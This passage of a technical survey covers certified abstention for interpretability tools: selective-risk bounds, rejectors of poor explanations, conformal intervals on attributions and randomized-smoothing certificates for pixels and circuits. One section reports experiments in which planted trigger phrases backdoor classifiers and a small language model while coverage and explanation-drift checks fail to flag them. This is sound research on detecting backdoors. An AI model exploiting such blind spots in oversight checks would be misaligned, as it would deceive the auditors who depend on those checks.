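| 6 | 60 | 1 | 11.1% | Accept fewer |
| 7 | 59 | 0 | 8.0% | Stop |

The auditor can now state with 95% confidence that at most 8.0% of the tool's answers above this threshold are wrong, for models drawn from the same source. The tool made no errors on the 59 accepted cases, so the bound is above zero only because the sample is small.

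With more data, the bound comes much closer to the observed error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated an image classifier on about 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and allowed a 0.1% chance that the bound would fail. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 2%, it answered 84.7% and got 1.49% of those wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same procedure to decide when software should name a molecule from its mass spectrum.

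The guarantee has two technical weaknesses. First, the threshold is the score of one of the calibration cases, and Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, points out that counting this case requires an extra assumption about how errors depend on confidence. Without it, the example has 58 cases and a bound of 8.2%. Second, each threshold in the search can depend on earlier errors, but the proof treats the thresholds as fixed.

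Fixing the candidate thresholds in advance using separate data avoids both problems. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) does this for another CIFAR-10 classifier. Another solution is to choose a threshold on one labelled set and check it once on a second, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead.

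A small calibration set may not be able to certify anything. Even with no errors at all, a tool needs at least

n ≥ ln(1/δ′) / −ln(1 − target)

accepted cases, where δ′ is the failure chance allowed for each threshold. Balaji calculates that a 10% target, a 10% failure chance and 20 candidate thresholds require 51 accepted cases without an error. A 5% target requires 104. An auditor who wants to certify a 2% error rate with 95% confidence, using one threshold fixed in advance, needs 149 correct answers in a row.

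Balaji also found that certificates can be less reliable when a procedure seldom issues them. The failure chance δ covers all calibration sets, including those for which the procedure certifies nothing and so can't be wrong. If the procedure issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong may be as high as δ/P. In one simulation, the procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, although the overall failure rate was far below the permitted 10%. These failures were mild, since the true risk was usually only 4% to 12% above the target (10.4% to 11.2% for a target of 10%). Still, before relying on a certificate, an auditor should ask how often the procedure would issue one.

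### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A tool may abstain for two different reasons, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. In *ambiguity rejection*, the training data includes many similar cases, but the tool can't tell which answer is right, either because the same evidence occurs with different answers or because the tool's model is too simple. More data of the same kind may not help. In *novelty rejection*, the case is unlike anything in the training data, so the tool has no basis for an answer.

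A confidence score usually detects ambiguous inputs but misses unfamiliar ones. For example, a probe might separate "true" from "false" activations with a flat boundary and grow more confident with distance from it. An ordinary activation at a distance of 2 might get a confidence of 88%, while an activation unlike any in training might lie at a distance of 10 and get 99.995%.

A familiarity score has the opposite weakness. An activation on the boundary may have hundreds of close neighbours in the training data, half of them true and half false, so it scores as familiar even though either answer is equally likely. Hendrickx and colleagues explain the difference by what each method learns. A classifier learns how likely each answer is for a given input, P(Y | X), while a novelty detector learns how common the input is, P(X). A model of both together could do both jobs, but with high-dimensional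 inputs it needs huge amounts of data or strong assumptions.

It is simpler to calculate two scores and combine them. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best combination for a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers. Let r(x) be the chance that the tool's answer is wrong if the input is familiar, and let g(x) be how common such an input is among outliers relative to familiar inputs. The best rule abstains when

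r(x) + w · g(x)

exceeds a cut-off. The weight w depends on how harmful it is to answer on an outlier and on the share of familiar inputs that the tool must answer. If errors and accepted outliers matter equally and the tool must answer 90% of familiar inputs, w is 0.9.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the tool answers a clear and familiar case with r = 0.05 and g = 0.1, which scores 0.14. It abstains on an ambiguous case with r = 0.45 and g = 0.1, which scores 0.54, and on a strange case with r = 0.02 and g = 2, which scores 1.82. A rule based on confidence alone would have answered the strange case because its r is so low.

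Franc and colleagues tested abstaining based on confidence, a novelty score, or both, using an ImageNet classifier and five sets of outlier images. They measured a combined error that gave equal weight to errors on familiar images and accepted outliers. Depending on the outliers, this combined error was 9% to 17% with confidence alone, 11% to 14% with the novelty score alone, and 4% to 8% with both. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also recommend combining two scores.

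In that test, the novelty detector was trained on outliers from the same sources as the test images, an advantage real users rarely have. Franc and colleagues prove that familiar data alone can't guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every kind of outlier. Their practical method also needs unlabelled inputs from real use, including some outliers, and it performed similarly in their tests.

Adding another score can also make abstention worse. Gogulapati measured how well different scores separated right from wrong answers on ordinary test images. Two confidence measures together had an AUROC of 0.924, and adding the distance from typical images of the predicted class lowered it to 0.881. With 250 calibration images, the combination that included distance could not certify a 5% error rate. This doesn't contradict the ImageNet result, because the test contained no unfamiliar images for the distance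 score to detect, and the distance measure was very simple. An auditor should add a novelty score when unfamiliar cases are likely, and should test it on such cases.

### Learning to reject poor explanations

In all of this work, the tool abstains when its answer is likely to be wrong. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations. The system has three parts: a target model f that makes a prediction, an explainer e that produces an attribution, and a rejector that gives the explanation a quality score φ(x, f, e). If the score is below a threshold τ, the user receives neither the prediction nor the explanation; otherwise, the user receives both.

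The rejector is separate because confidence in a prediction does not imply confidence in its explanation, as discussed in the first section. For example, a model may recognise the right class from an irrelevant detail that happens to appear with it.

Their rejector, called REX, is a small classifier that learns from explanations labelled as good or poor. It receives three kinds of input:

- the attribution scores themselves
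- a measure of *faithfulness*, which is high if changing the features marked as important changes the prediction a lot and changing the others barely affects it
- a measure of *stability*, which is the average correlation between the explanation and ten others from repeated runs of the explainer.

People who label an explanation can also flag individual scores as wrong. REX uses these flags to create extra training examples. If an explanation is good overall, small changes to its flagged scores should not make it poor, so REX adds slightly altered copies with the same label. This improved the results by about 2%.

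Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX on SHAP explanations of simple linear classifiers, using five datasets. The AUROC is the chance that a good explanation scores higher than a poor one. The table compares REX with the best of four alternatives: the target model's confidence, the novelty of the input, the novelty of the explanation, and a model that predicts human ratings.

| Dataset | What the target model predicts | REX | Best rival |
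|---|---|---|---|
| iknl | Whether a breast cancer patient needs surgery (synthetic records) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| sleepstage | Whether a person is asleep, from brain waves | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| celeba | The gender of a person in a photograph | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| adult | Whether a person has a high income | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| compas | Whether a person will reoffend | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Confidence and input novelty, the usual bases for abstaining, predicted explanation quality poorly. On the cancer data, confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 and input novelty 0.61. On the income data, they had 0.58 and 0.63. On the sleep data, input novelty had 0.54 and confidence only 0.24, so the most confident predictions tended to have the worst explanations. Reversing the confidence ranking would have given 0.76, almost as good as REX, but nobody could have known to reverse it without labelled explanations.

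The researchers also asked people to judge explanations. They trained a model to estimate the chance that a football shot becomes a goal, and produced explanations for 1,050 shots from Italy's top division. Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as poor. The researchers removed careless participants and explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly, leaving 718 explanations. On these, REX had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.46 for confidence and 0.39 for input novelty.

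### What counts as a good explanation?

The high scores on the five datasets are less impressive than they look, because no person judged those explanations. An explanation counted as good if it passed three computed tests: it was plausible, not among the 10% least faithful, and not among the 10% least stable. To decide plausibility, the researchers listed features that should or should not matter and checked whether more than half of them had suitable scores. REX receives the faithfulness, stability and attribution scores as inputs, so it only had to learn a fixed formula of them.

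The formula was especially simple for the reoffending data. The list contained two features, sex and race, and neither should matter, so an explanation was plausible only if both scored exactly zero. An AUROC of 0.99 shows that REX learned to check this.

In another version of the experiment, a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged plausibility. REX's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.70 on the reoffending data and from 0.94 to 0.71 on the income data, but it rose slightly on the cancer data and to 0.87 on the sleep data. REX still outperformed its rivals on all five datasets. The language model's ratings may be noisy, but the two large falls are also consistent with the original labels being unusually easy to learn.

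A more serious problem for an auditor is that plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. Suppose the reoffending model uses race, and an explanation correctly reports this. The explanation is faithful, but the formula labels it poor because race should not matter. REX would learn to withhold the explanation that reveals the discrimination. Withholding the prediction may be sensible if the user is a judge who might act on it, but an auditor needs to see the explanation.

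The football study has the same limitation. Raters judged how well each explanation matched how they would explain the prediction themselves. They could not know how the model had calculated it, so the AUROC of 0.64 measures how well REX predicts human agreement. The researchers also removed about a third of the explanations, including those that divided the raters most, so REX might do worse on the full set.

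### Giving REX a guarantee

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that REX rejects a chosen share of explanations, such as the share of poor ones in the training data. This controls how often REX abstains, but it doesn't limit the share of released explanations that are poor.

A fresh calibration set could provide the missing bound. The auditor would train REX and choose a threshold as before, then collect new labelled explanations not used in either step. The auditor would count how many of these explanations REX releases and how many of the released ones are poor, then apply the binomial formula once. *SIFT* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a related tool that detects when a language model's written reasoning is unfaithful.

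Suppose REX releases 40 of 200 new explanations and 7 of the 40 are poor, an observed rate of 17.5%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 30% of released explanations are poor. With 2,000 new explanations and the same proportions, the limit falls to about 21%.

More calibration data can't bring the limit below the true rate, which depends on how well REX ranks explanations. Suppose the AUROC is 0.64, as in the football study, that 30% of all explanations are poor, and that the scores of good and poor explanations follow bell curves of equal width. If REX released only the best-scoring fifth, about 17% of those would still be poor.

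The guarantee would also cover only the quality that the labels measure. With ratings like those in the football study, the guarantee would limit the share of explanations that people find implausible. To limit the share that misdescribe the model, the auditor needs calibration cases where the true mechanism is known, such as models with planted behaviour.

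## What can an error bar on an attribution guarantee?

A rejector such as REX withholds a whole explanation, but a tool with error bars can abstain on one feature at a time. The tool reports that a feature raised the output if the interval around its score lies entirely above zero, and that it lowered the output if the interval lies entirely below zero. If the interval includes zero, the tool reports "undetermined". How far an auditor can rely on these reports depends on which quantity the interval covers.

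### Error bars that reflect only sampling

LIME, a common attribution method, makes many copies of an input with random features removed and runs the target model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the coefficients as the attribution. A second run uses different copies and gives different coefficients. To measure this variation, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and a similar version of SHAP called BayesSHAP. Both assume that

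output = sum of the coefficients of the features present + error.

They start with a broad prior distribution over the coefficients, update it on the observed outputs, and report a 95% *credible interval* for each coefficient. If the assumptions hold, each coefficient lies in its interval with 95% probability.

For one defendant in a dataset on reoffending, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature clearly mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the defendant's sex clearly came first. The method can also estimate how many copies it needs. If s² is the average squared error of the fit and π is the average weight of a copy, a 95% interval of ±W takes about

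N = 4 · s² · 1.96² / (π · W²)

copies. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the number ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required.

These intervals shrink as the number of copies grows, even if a linear model describes the target model poorly. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains exactly one of two words, and a message contains both. Removing either word would get the message blocked. But across the random copies, each word triggers a block as often as it prevents one, so the linear fit gives both a coefficient of about 0. With equal weights, the interval is about ±0.20 after 100 copies and ±0.02 after 10,000, so the auditor would become more confident that neither word matters.

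Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, the uncertainty about the coefficients falls to zero as the number of copies grows, while the error term converges to the mismatch between the linear model and the target model. In the filter example, the error's standard deviation stays at 0.5, as large as the output's. A tool should therefore abstain when the error term is large, even if the intervals are narrow.

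The test of the intervals has the same problem, because its "true" coefficients came from running the same method with 10,000 copies. The 95% intervals from 100 copies contained these coefficients 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP, which shows how well each method predicts its own result with more copies. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) describes an earlier method, CXPlain, which trains a separate model to produce explanations and estimates their variance by resampling. Its intervals also measure variation within the method.

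### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead compares a tool's answers with true values. Suppose an auditor has 99 calibration cases with a known true attribution for some feature. For each case, the auditor computes the error, meaning the distance between the reported and the true score. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, turns these errors into an interval for a new case:

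1. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, every ordering of their errors is equally likely. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) puts it, the rank of the new score is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1.
2. The new error is therefore no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error with probability k/(n + 1), assuming no ties.
3. To cover the true value with probability at least 1 − α, the auditor takes k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 99 and α = 10%, k is 90.

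If the 90th smallest error is 0.12, a reported score of +0.30 gets an interval from 0.18 to 0.42, and the tool reports that the feature raised the output. A reported score of +0.05 gets an interval from −0.07 to 0.17, so the tool abstains.

The argument requires exchangeability, which often fails when auditors apply a probe to inputs unlike its calibration cases. It doesn't require the tool to be accurate or its errors to follow a bell curve. A poor tool has large errors and wide intervals. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, so only an infinite interval can guarantee 90% coverage and the tool must abstain on everything.

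### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee holds only on average across cases. Suppose 90% of prompts are in English, and the tool's error is below 0.12 on all of these and above 0.12 on all the others. Intervals of ±0.12 then contain the true value for 90% of prompts overall, but for none of the non-English prompts.

The 90% also doesn't apply to the signs the tool reports. The tool reports a sign only when an interval excludes zero, and coverage can be much lower on selected cases, as with the shortest lists in the first section. An auditor who wants to limit wrong signs should bound the selective risk directly, using the procedure in the previous section.

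The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. An auditor usually has only one set, and the coverage it gives may be above or below 90%. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, this realised coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(90, 10), as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 3 percentage points.

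About 95% of calibration sets of this size give a coverage between 83% and 95%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the distribution's lower tail shows how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

Larger calibration sets reduce the variation in realised coverage. With 1,000 cases, about 96% of its distribution lies between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), and Angelopoulos and Bates consider this size sufficient for most purposes. An auditor with only 99 cases can set a more cautious threshold by using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. Realised coverage then follows Beta(95, 5), and the chance that it is below 90% is about 2.5%.

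### Controlling other kinds of error

An interval either contains the true value or misses it, but other errors are a matter of degree, as when a tool that highlights important words finds eight out of ten. *Conformal risk control* extends the method to losses that measure such errors. The tool must have a setting λ, and raising λ must make the tool more conservative, for example by highlighting more words. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as λ increases. One suitable loss is the share of truly important words that the tool misses. This is a false negative rate, a type of loss that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lists among its examples.

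The auditor picks the smallest λ for which

(sum of the calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

*CARE* (2026), which uses this rule to limit false statements in medical summaries, states that the rule guarantees an expected loss of at most α on a new case. The added 1 accounts for the worst possible loss on that case. With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If every loss is 0 or 1, this allows nine misses, which gives the same threshold as the 90th smallest error. Split conformal prediction is therefore a special case of this rule.

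Like the coverage guarantee, the 10% limit on missed important words applies to the average across texts. A tool can meet it by missing a tenth of the important words in every text, or by missing all of them in a tenth of the texts and none in the rest.

The requirement that the loss never rises is essential. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the original paper, constructs losses that violate it and bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Selective risk also violates the requirement, because it can rise when a tool answers fewer questions. Two papers relax the requirement. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows any bounded loss if the auditor chooses from a finite list of settings. The expected loss may then exceed the target by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of settings and shrinks with more calibration cases. *Conformal Risk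 Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee also follows if the selection rule is stable, meaning that one extra case has little effect on the result.

### Where do the true explanations come from?

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both need true values for the calibration cases. A weather forecaster can wait and see whether it rains, but no comparable observation shows how much each word contributed to a model's output. Researchers have four main substitutes for these true values, and each changes what the interval covers.

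| Substitute | What the interval covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism that the researchers planted | The score that the planted mechanism implies | The audited model may not resemble the calibration models |
| Expert annotation | What experts would mark as relevant | The model may rely on something else |
| A costlier reference explanation | The score that the costlier method would give | Both methods may share the same blind spot |
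| A computed measure of faithfulness or stability | The result of the next explanation on that measure | An explanation can do well on the measure and still mislead |

The easiest reference to obtain is a run of the same method that uses more computation. An auditor could run SHAP on 99 inputs, once with a few hundred samples and once with every subset of features. If the 90th smallest difference between the two scores is 0.04, an interval of ±0.04 around a quick SHAP score will contain the exact score with at least 90% probability. This saves computing time, but the exact score may not answer the auditor's question. The loan applicant in the second section had an exact score of +0.3 for income under both bank models, although a higher income would help under only one of them.

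Some conformal intervals avoid the problem by covering the score that a feature will receive on a new input. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) gives such an interval for Shapley values. An interval from −0.1 to 0.4 for age would describe how the scores vary from person to person, not how far any one score is from the truth.

### The explanation of an unknown model

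Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish two uses of explanations. An auditor wants to know how a trained model works, while a scientist may use the model to learn how the world works. Their intervals are for the scientist and cover the explanation of the best possible model, which is the process that generated the data if that process is among the models considered.

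Nobody can observe this best model, so their conformal method creates calibration cases by simulation:

1. Draw a model at random from a prior distribution over plausible models, and compute its explanation.
2. Use this model to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a second model on these labels and compute its explanation.
4. Record the distance between the two explanations.

After 100 repetitions, the 96th smallest distance gives a 95% interval around the explanation of the model trained on the real data. The guarantee holds on average over models drawn from the prior.

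They also propose a Bayesian method and a frequentist method. The Bayesian method draws models from the posterior distribution and reports the range of their explanations. The frequentist method needs no prior and reports the full range of explanations among all models whose training loss is close to the lowest achievable.

Marx and colleagues tested all three on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The target was 95%.

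| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining many refitted models (baseline) | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The baseline fails for much the same reason as BayesLIME in the filter example. Resampling measures how much the refitted models vary, so it can't detect an error they share. In an illustration with similar data, the refitted models agreed with one another but consistently underestimated the importance of one feature.

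Coverage also depends on the prior. When the researchers drew the true models from a distribution whose mean differed from the prior's, the Bayesian method's coverage fell to 75% and the conformal method's rose to 99%. The conformal guarantee no longer applied, however, so another wrong prior might have lowered that method's coverage.

These intervals can be far too wide for an auditor. Suppose income and savings are almost perfectly correlated among a bank's customers, and the bank's loan model uses only income. A model that uses only savings would predict equally well, so the interval for income may stretch from zero to a large value. A scientist should conclude that the role of income is undetermined, but the auditor can establish that the bank's model uses income by changing the income and watching the output.

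### Concepts that people have labelled

Some networks have explanations built in. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts which human-chosen concepts, such as stripes, are present in an image, and then uses only these predictions to choose a label, such as "zebra". People can label the concepts in calibration images, which provides true values. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses these values to construct sets of concepts with a coverage guarantee.

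They tested the method on handwritten digits and on photographs. For the digits, the concept was the digit itself and the label was a range such as "4 or 5". For the photographs, the concept might be "baby" and the label "people". With a permitted error of 10%, the sets missed 9.4% of the true concepts for digits and 9.1% for photographs. With a permitted error of 5%, they missed 4.7% and 4.4%. A simpler method, which uses the network's raw probabilities and has no guarantee, missed 7.3% for photographs when the permitted error was 5%.

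The guarantee covers which concepts people see in the image, but not how much the network relied on each one. A network might detect stripes correctly but give them almost no weight when it labels the image "zebra".

Other self-explaining networks learn their own concepts, called prototypes, that have no human labels. To calibrate intervals without those labels, Qian and colleagues measure how far the network's similarity scores for the prototypes would have to move for it to predict the correct label with low loss. The intervals therefore cover scores that would support the correct label, but these scores may not describe the image correctly.

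### Intervals inherited from the prediction

*Calibrated Explanations*, a method that Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) present in a paper of the same name, puts an interval around each feature's weight without any true explanations. It relies on *Venn-Abers prediction*, which turns a classifier's score into a range of probabilities. The method adds the new case to the calibration set twice, first labelled "no" and then labelled "yes". Each time it fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, and reads off the probability of "yes". The results, p₀ and p₁, are the ends of the range. A single estimate comes from

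p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

To weigh a feature, the method changes its value, repeats the calculation, and subtracts the new probability from the original. Suppose the calibrated probability that a borrower will default is 0.80. With a different employment status, the probability range is 0.50 to 0.62, which gives a single estimate of 0.55. The weight of employment status is then 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, with an interval from 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18 to 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If a feature has several alternative values, the method averages over them.

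Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024) explain in *Ensured* that one end of a Venn-Abers range is a perfectly calibrated probability, though the user can't know which end. This guarantee concerns how often borrowers default. It doesn't extend to the weight, because the calculation treats the original 0.80 as exact even though it has its own range, and because the altered borrower is artificial and may not be exchangeable with the real borrowers in the calibration set.

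The interval is still useful as a warning that the calibration data provide little information about borrowers with such scores. But a feature's weight measures its effect on the calibrated probability, which can stay constant over a range of scores. A feature could therefore change the target model's score and still receive a weight of zero.

### Guarantees for computed measures

Faithfulness and stability measures need no human labels. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) tests faithfulness by checking whether the model still predicts the same class when it sees only the pixels marked as important. For each calibration image, the method ranks the pixels by attribution score and finds the highest cut-off that preserves the class when all pixels below it are set to a baseline value. A conformal threshold based on these cut-offs then determines which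 pixels to keep in a new image.

Any attribution method can pass this test if it keeps enough pixels, but one that assigns scores at random might have to keep the entire image. The size of the set of kept pixels therefore indicates how informative the explanation is. Among five methods tested on six datasets, FastSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, best combined small sets with preserved predictions.

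The guarantee covers only whether the set includes the pixels above the new image's own cut-off. Those pixels are sufficient by themselves, but the set usually includes others, which can change the predicted class. For example, the pixels of a dog might be enough for "dog", but adding part of a nearby cat might change the prediction to "cat". The printed formula is also off by one, so with 99 calibration images and a permitted error of 10%, it guarantees only 89% coverage instead of 90%. The difference is negligible for large calibration sets.

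*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes a broader scheme. It first proves that no test of a model's predictions can replace a test of its explanations. The proof uses two models that differ only in the weight they give to a feature that is always zero in the test data, such as a rare phrase. The models make identical predictions in every test, but one fails once the phrase appears.

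Their scheme defines a *competence envelope*, a region of operating conditions in which both the predictions and the explanations are reliable. The conditions include how far the data have drifted, how scarce the training data were, whether someone has tampered with the data, and how much computing power is available. Outside the region, the system abstains or hands the case to a person.

The proposal for explanations is to put conformal bounds on their faithfulness and instability. With 99 calibration explanations, the fifth smallest faithfulness score is a lower bound on a new explanation's faithfulness score with 95% probability. The 95th smallest instability score is an upper bound on its instability score with the same probability, so both bounds hold at least 90% of the time. When gradients are too unstable, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest measuring agreement with expert annotations.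 For deep networks, they also mention randomized smoothing, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input.

Their main experiments use a simpler quantity. They combine a model's attributions into one profile and compare it with a reference profile of the same kind of model. The drift S is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two profiles, so identical profiles have a drift of 0. The limit is 0.20. The calculation doesn't compare explanations with the truth, so if the reference model relied on a misleading cue, a new model that relied on it equally would have no drift.

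In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict which war-related Telegram messages people would forward widely. With only 300 training messages, S was 0.33, above the limit, while the prediction sets still had 91% coverage. With 2,400 training messages, S was an acceptable 0.18, but coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May. Each check caught a problem that the other missed. However, the set-up meant that S could not detect the drift, because the researchers calculated it from the trained model and a fixed reference, which gives the same value for every month. S also cannot identify which individual explanations to withhold.

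In another experiment, they planted a rare cue in the training messages so that an attacker could later use it to trigger a false prediction. As they planted it in more messages, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while coverage stayed at its 90% target. Explanation drift also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18. This is a useful signal, but the drift stayed below the check's limit of 0.20, so the check would have accepted the compromised model.

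For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, explanation drift was at or above the limit for every size of training set, so a tool with this rule would nearly always abstain. When the researchers planted a trigger phrase, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, but neither coverage nor the explanation profile revealed it. They had computed both on texts without the trigger.

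## How can a tool certify some pixels or circuit parts and abstain on the rest?

Conformal methods need calibration cases with known answers, which auditors seldom have for explanations, but stability certificates work without them. They build on the voting scheme from the first section, in which a tool abstains on any pixel or circuit component where the vote is close. Where the vote is clear, a theorem guarantees that no change up to a stated size can reverse it. Researchers call this technique *randomized smoothing*.

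### Voting on pixels

The pixel method of Anani and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run an attribution method on the image, and label the highest-scoring K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
2. Repeat this on 100 copies of the image, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the colour values of each copy.
3. For each pixel, count the copies that gave it a 1.
4. Mark the pixel as important if the count is high enough to conclude that its true share of 1s (the share over infinitely many copies) exceeds a threshold τ. Mark it as unimportant if the same holds for 0s. Otherwise, abstain.

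Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) introduced the scheme in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They decide for each pixel separately whether to abstain, because a single verdict on the whole image would fail whenever one pixel was unstable.

The certificate covers every image whose distance from the original is less than

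R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in all colour values. Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share τ of the area to its left. Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.75, which gives Φ⁻¹(τ) ≈ 0.674, and σ = 0.15, so R = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

The formula follows from the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. Changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d, but many copies in the new cloud could equally have come from the old one. In the worst case, a pixel's vote share falls from p to

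Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. A share of 75% falls to no less than 63% after a change of 0.05. At a distance of 0.10 it may reach 50%, and beyond that the majority can flip.

Such changes are tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.10 allows one value to change by 0.10, or all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image to change by 0.00026 each, which is about a fifteenth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

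The observed count has to exceed the threshold by a margin because 100 copies give only an estimate of a pixel's true share. If that share were exactly 75%, the pixel would get 89 or more votes less than 0.1% of the time, so 89 votes would be enough to certify one pixel. But the tool decides on 50,176 pixels at once. To be 99.9% confident about all of them together, it needs 96 votes per pixel under the simplest correction, which divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels. With τ = 0.95, even 100 votes out of 100 are too few, because a pixel with a true share of 95% would get all 100 votes 0.6% of the time. Anani and colleagues found that the tool certified nothing at this setting and needed more copies.

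### Which attribution methods earn certificates?

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using three measures. The first was the share of pixels on which the tool did not abstain. The second was the share of certified important pixels that lay in the correct quarter of a 2 × 2 grid of images from different classes, where chance would give 25%. The third was how quickly the classifier's confidence fell as they deleted the certified important pixels.

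RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the best balance. RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records the effect on the output. LRP passes the output score back through the network according to fixed rules. Both located the correct quarter almost perfectly when K was 10%. When Integrated Gradients scored pixels directly, the tool abstained on nearly every pixel.

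One can also score the coarse map in the network's last spatial layer and enlarge it to the size of the image. The tool then generally certified more pixels, and on non-transformer networks it certified the most for plain gradients and a variant, guided backpropagation. But these two methods located the correct quarter no better than chance. They produced a nearly constant, grid-like pattern, which noise hardly affects. The deletion measure did not reveal the problem, because removing pixels in a grid disrupts the classifier's prediction wherever the object is.

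The share of certified pixels can also be misleading. Suppose K is 10% and a method ranks the pixels at random on every copy. Each pixel then has a 90% chance of falling in the bottom 90% on each copy, which is above the 75% threshold. With enough copies, the tool would certify every pixel as unimportant and never abstain. An auditor should therefore separately count the pixels certified as important.

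### Voting on circuit components

For circuits, Anani and colleagues treat each component as a pixel and the list of examples as the image. One can't add Gaussian noise to a list, so every run deletes each example with probability p_del and searches for a circuit using the examples that remain. After 1,000 runs, the tool marks each component as in the circuit, out of it, or undecided.

The certificate covers edits to the list, where one edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The theorem behind it comes from Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, who used random deletion to protect malware detectors from small changes to a program file. The argument is easiest to follow for replacements. Suppose someone replaces r examples:

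1. With probability p_del^r, a run deletes all r of them. The run is then identical to one on the original list.
2. Only the other runs, a share of 1 − p_del^r, can give a different vote.
3. A component with vote share μ therefore keeps a share of at least

μ − 1 + p_del^r.

Huang and colleagues prove the same bound for any mixture of additions, removals and replacements. The majority is safe as long as the bound stays above one half. Setting μ = τ and solving for r gives

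r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del, rounded down.

For images, Anani and colleagues use p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1. A component with 95% of the votes is guaranteed to keep at least 55% after one edit, but only 31% after two.

All reported results have 99.9% confidence. The theorem covers one component at a time, but the procedure divides the 0.1% chance of error by the number of components, so the 99.9% applies to all of them jointly. In ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate neurons, a neuron needs 982 of the 1,000 votes to be certified. A neuron with 960 votes remains undecided, although its observed share is above 95%. The confidence accounts only for chance variation in the random deletions.

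Finding one circuit took 1.0 seconds, and certifying it with the 1,000 runs took only 2.4 seconds because the software scores each image once and reuses the scores in every run. An algorithm that can't combine separate scores for each example would not save this time.

### What can change on a rerun?

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged under any r edits, but their proof shows only that the majority vote on each component stays on the same side. The tool reports a component as "in" only if its vote share exceeds 95%. After one edit, the theorem guarantees such a component a share of only 55%, or 60% if every run selected it before the edit.

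If an auditor replaces one example and repeats the whole procedure, the tool may therefore abstain on components it certified before. It may also certify components it abstained on before, since the theorem doesn't cover those. Fischer and colleagues' theorem for pixels has the same gap. The auditor can claim that one edit will not turn a certified "in" into a majority for "out", but not that the circuit will stay the same. To guarantee the reported answer, the bound would have to exceed τ instead of one half. With τ = 0.95, this requires a deletion probability above 0.95.

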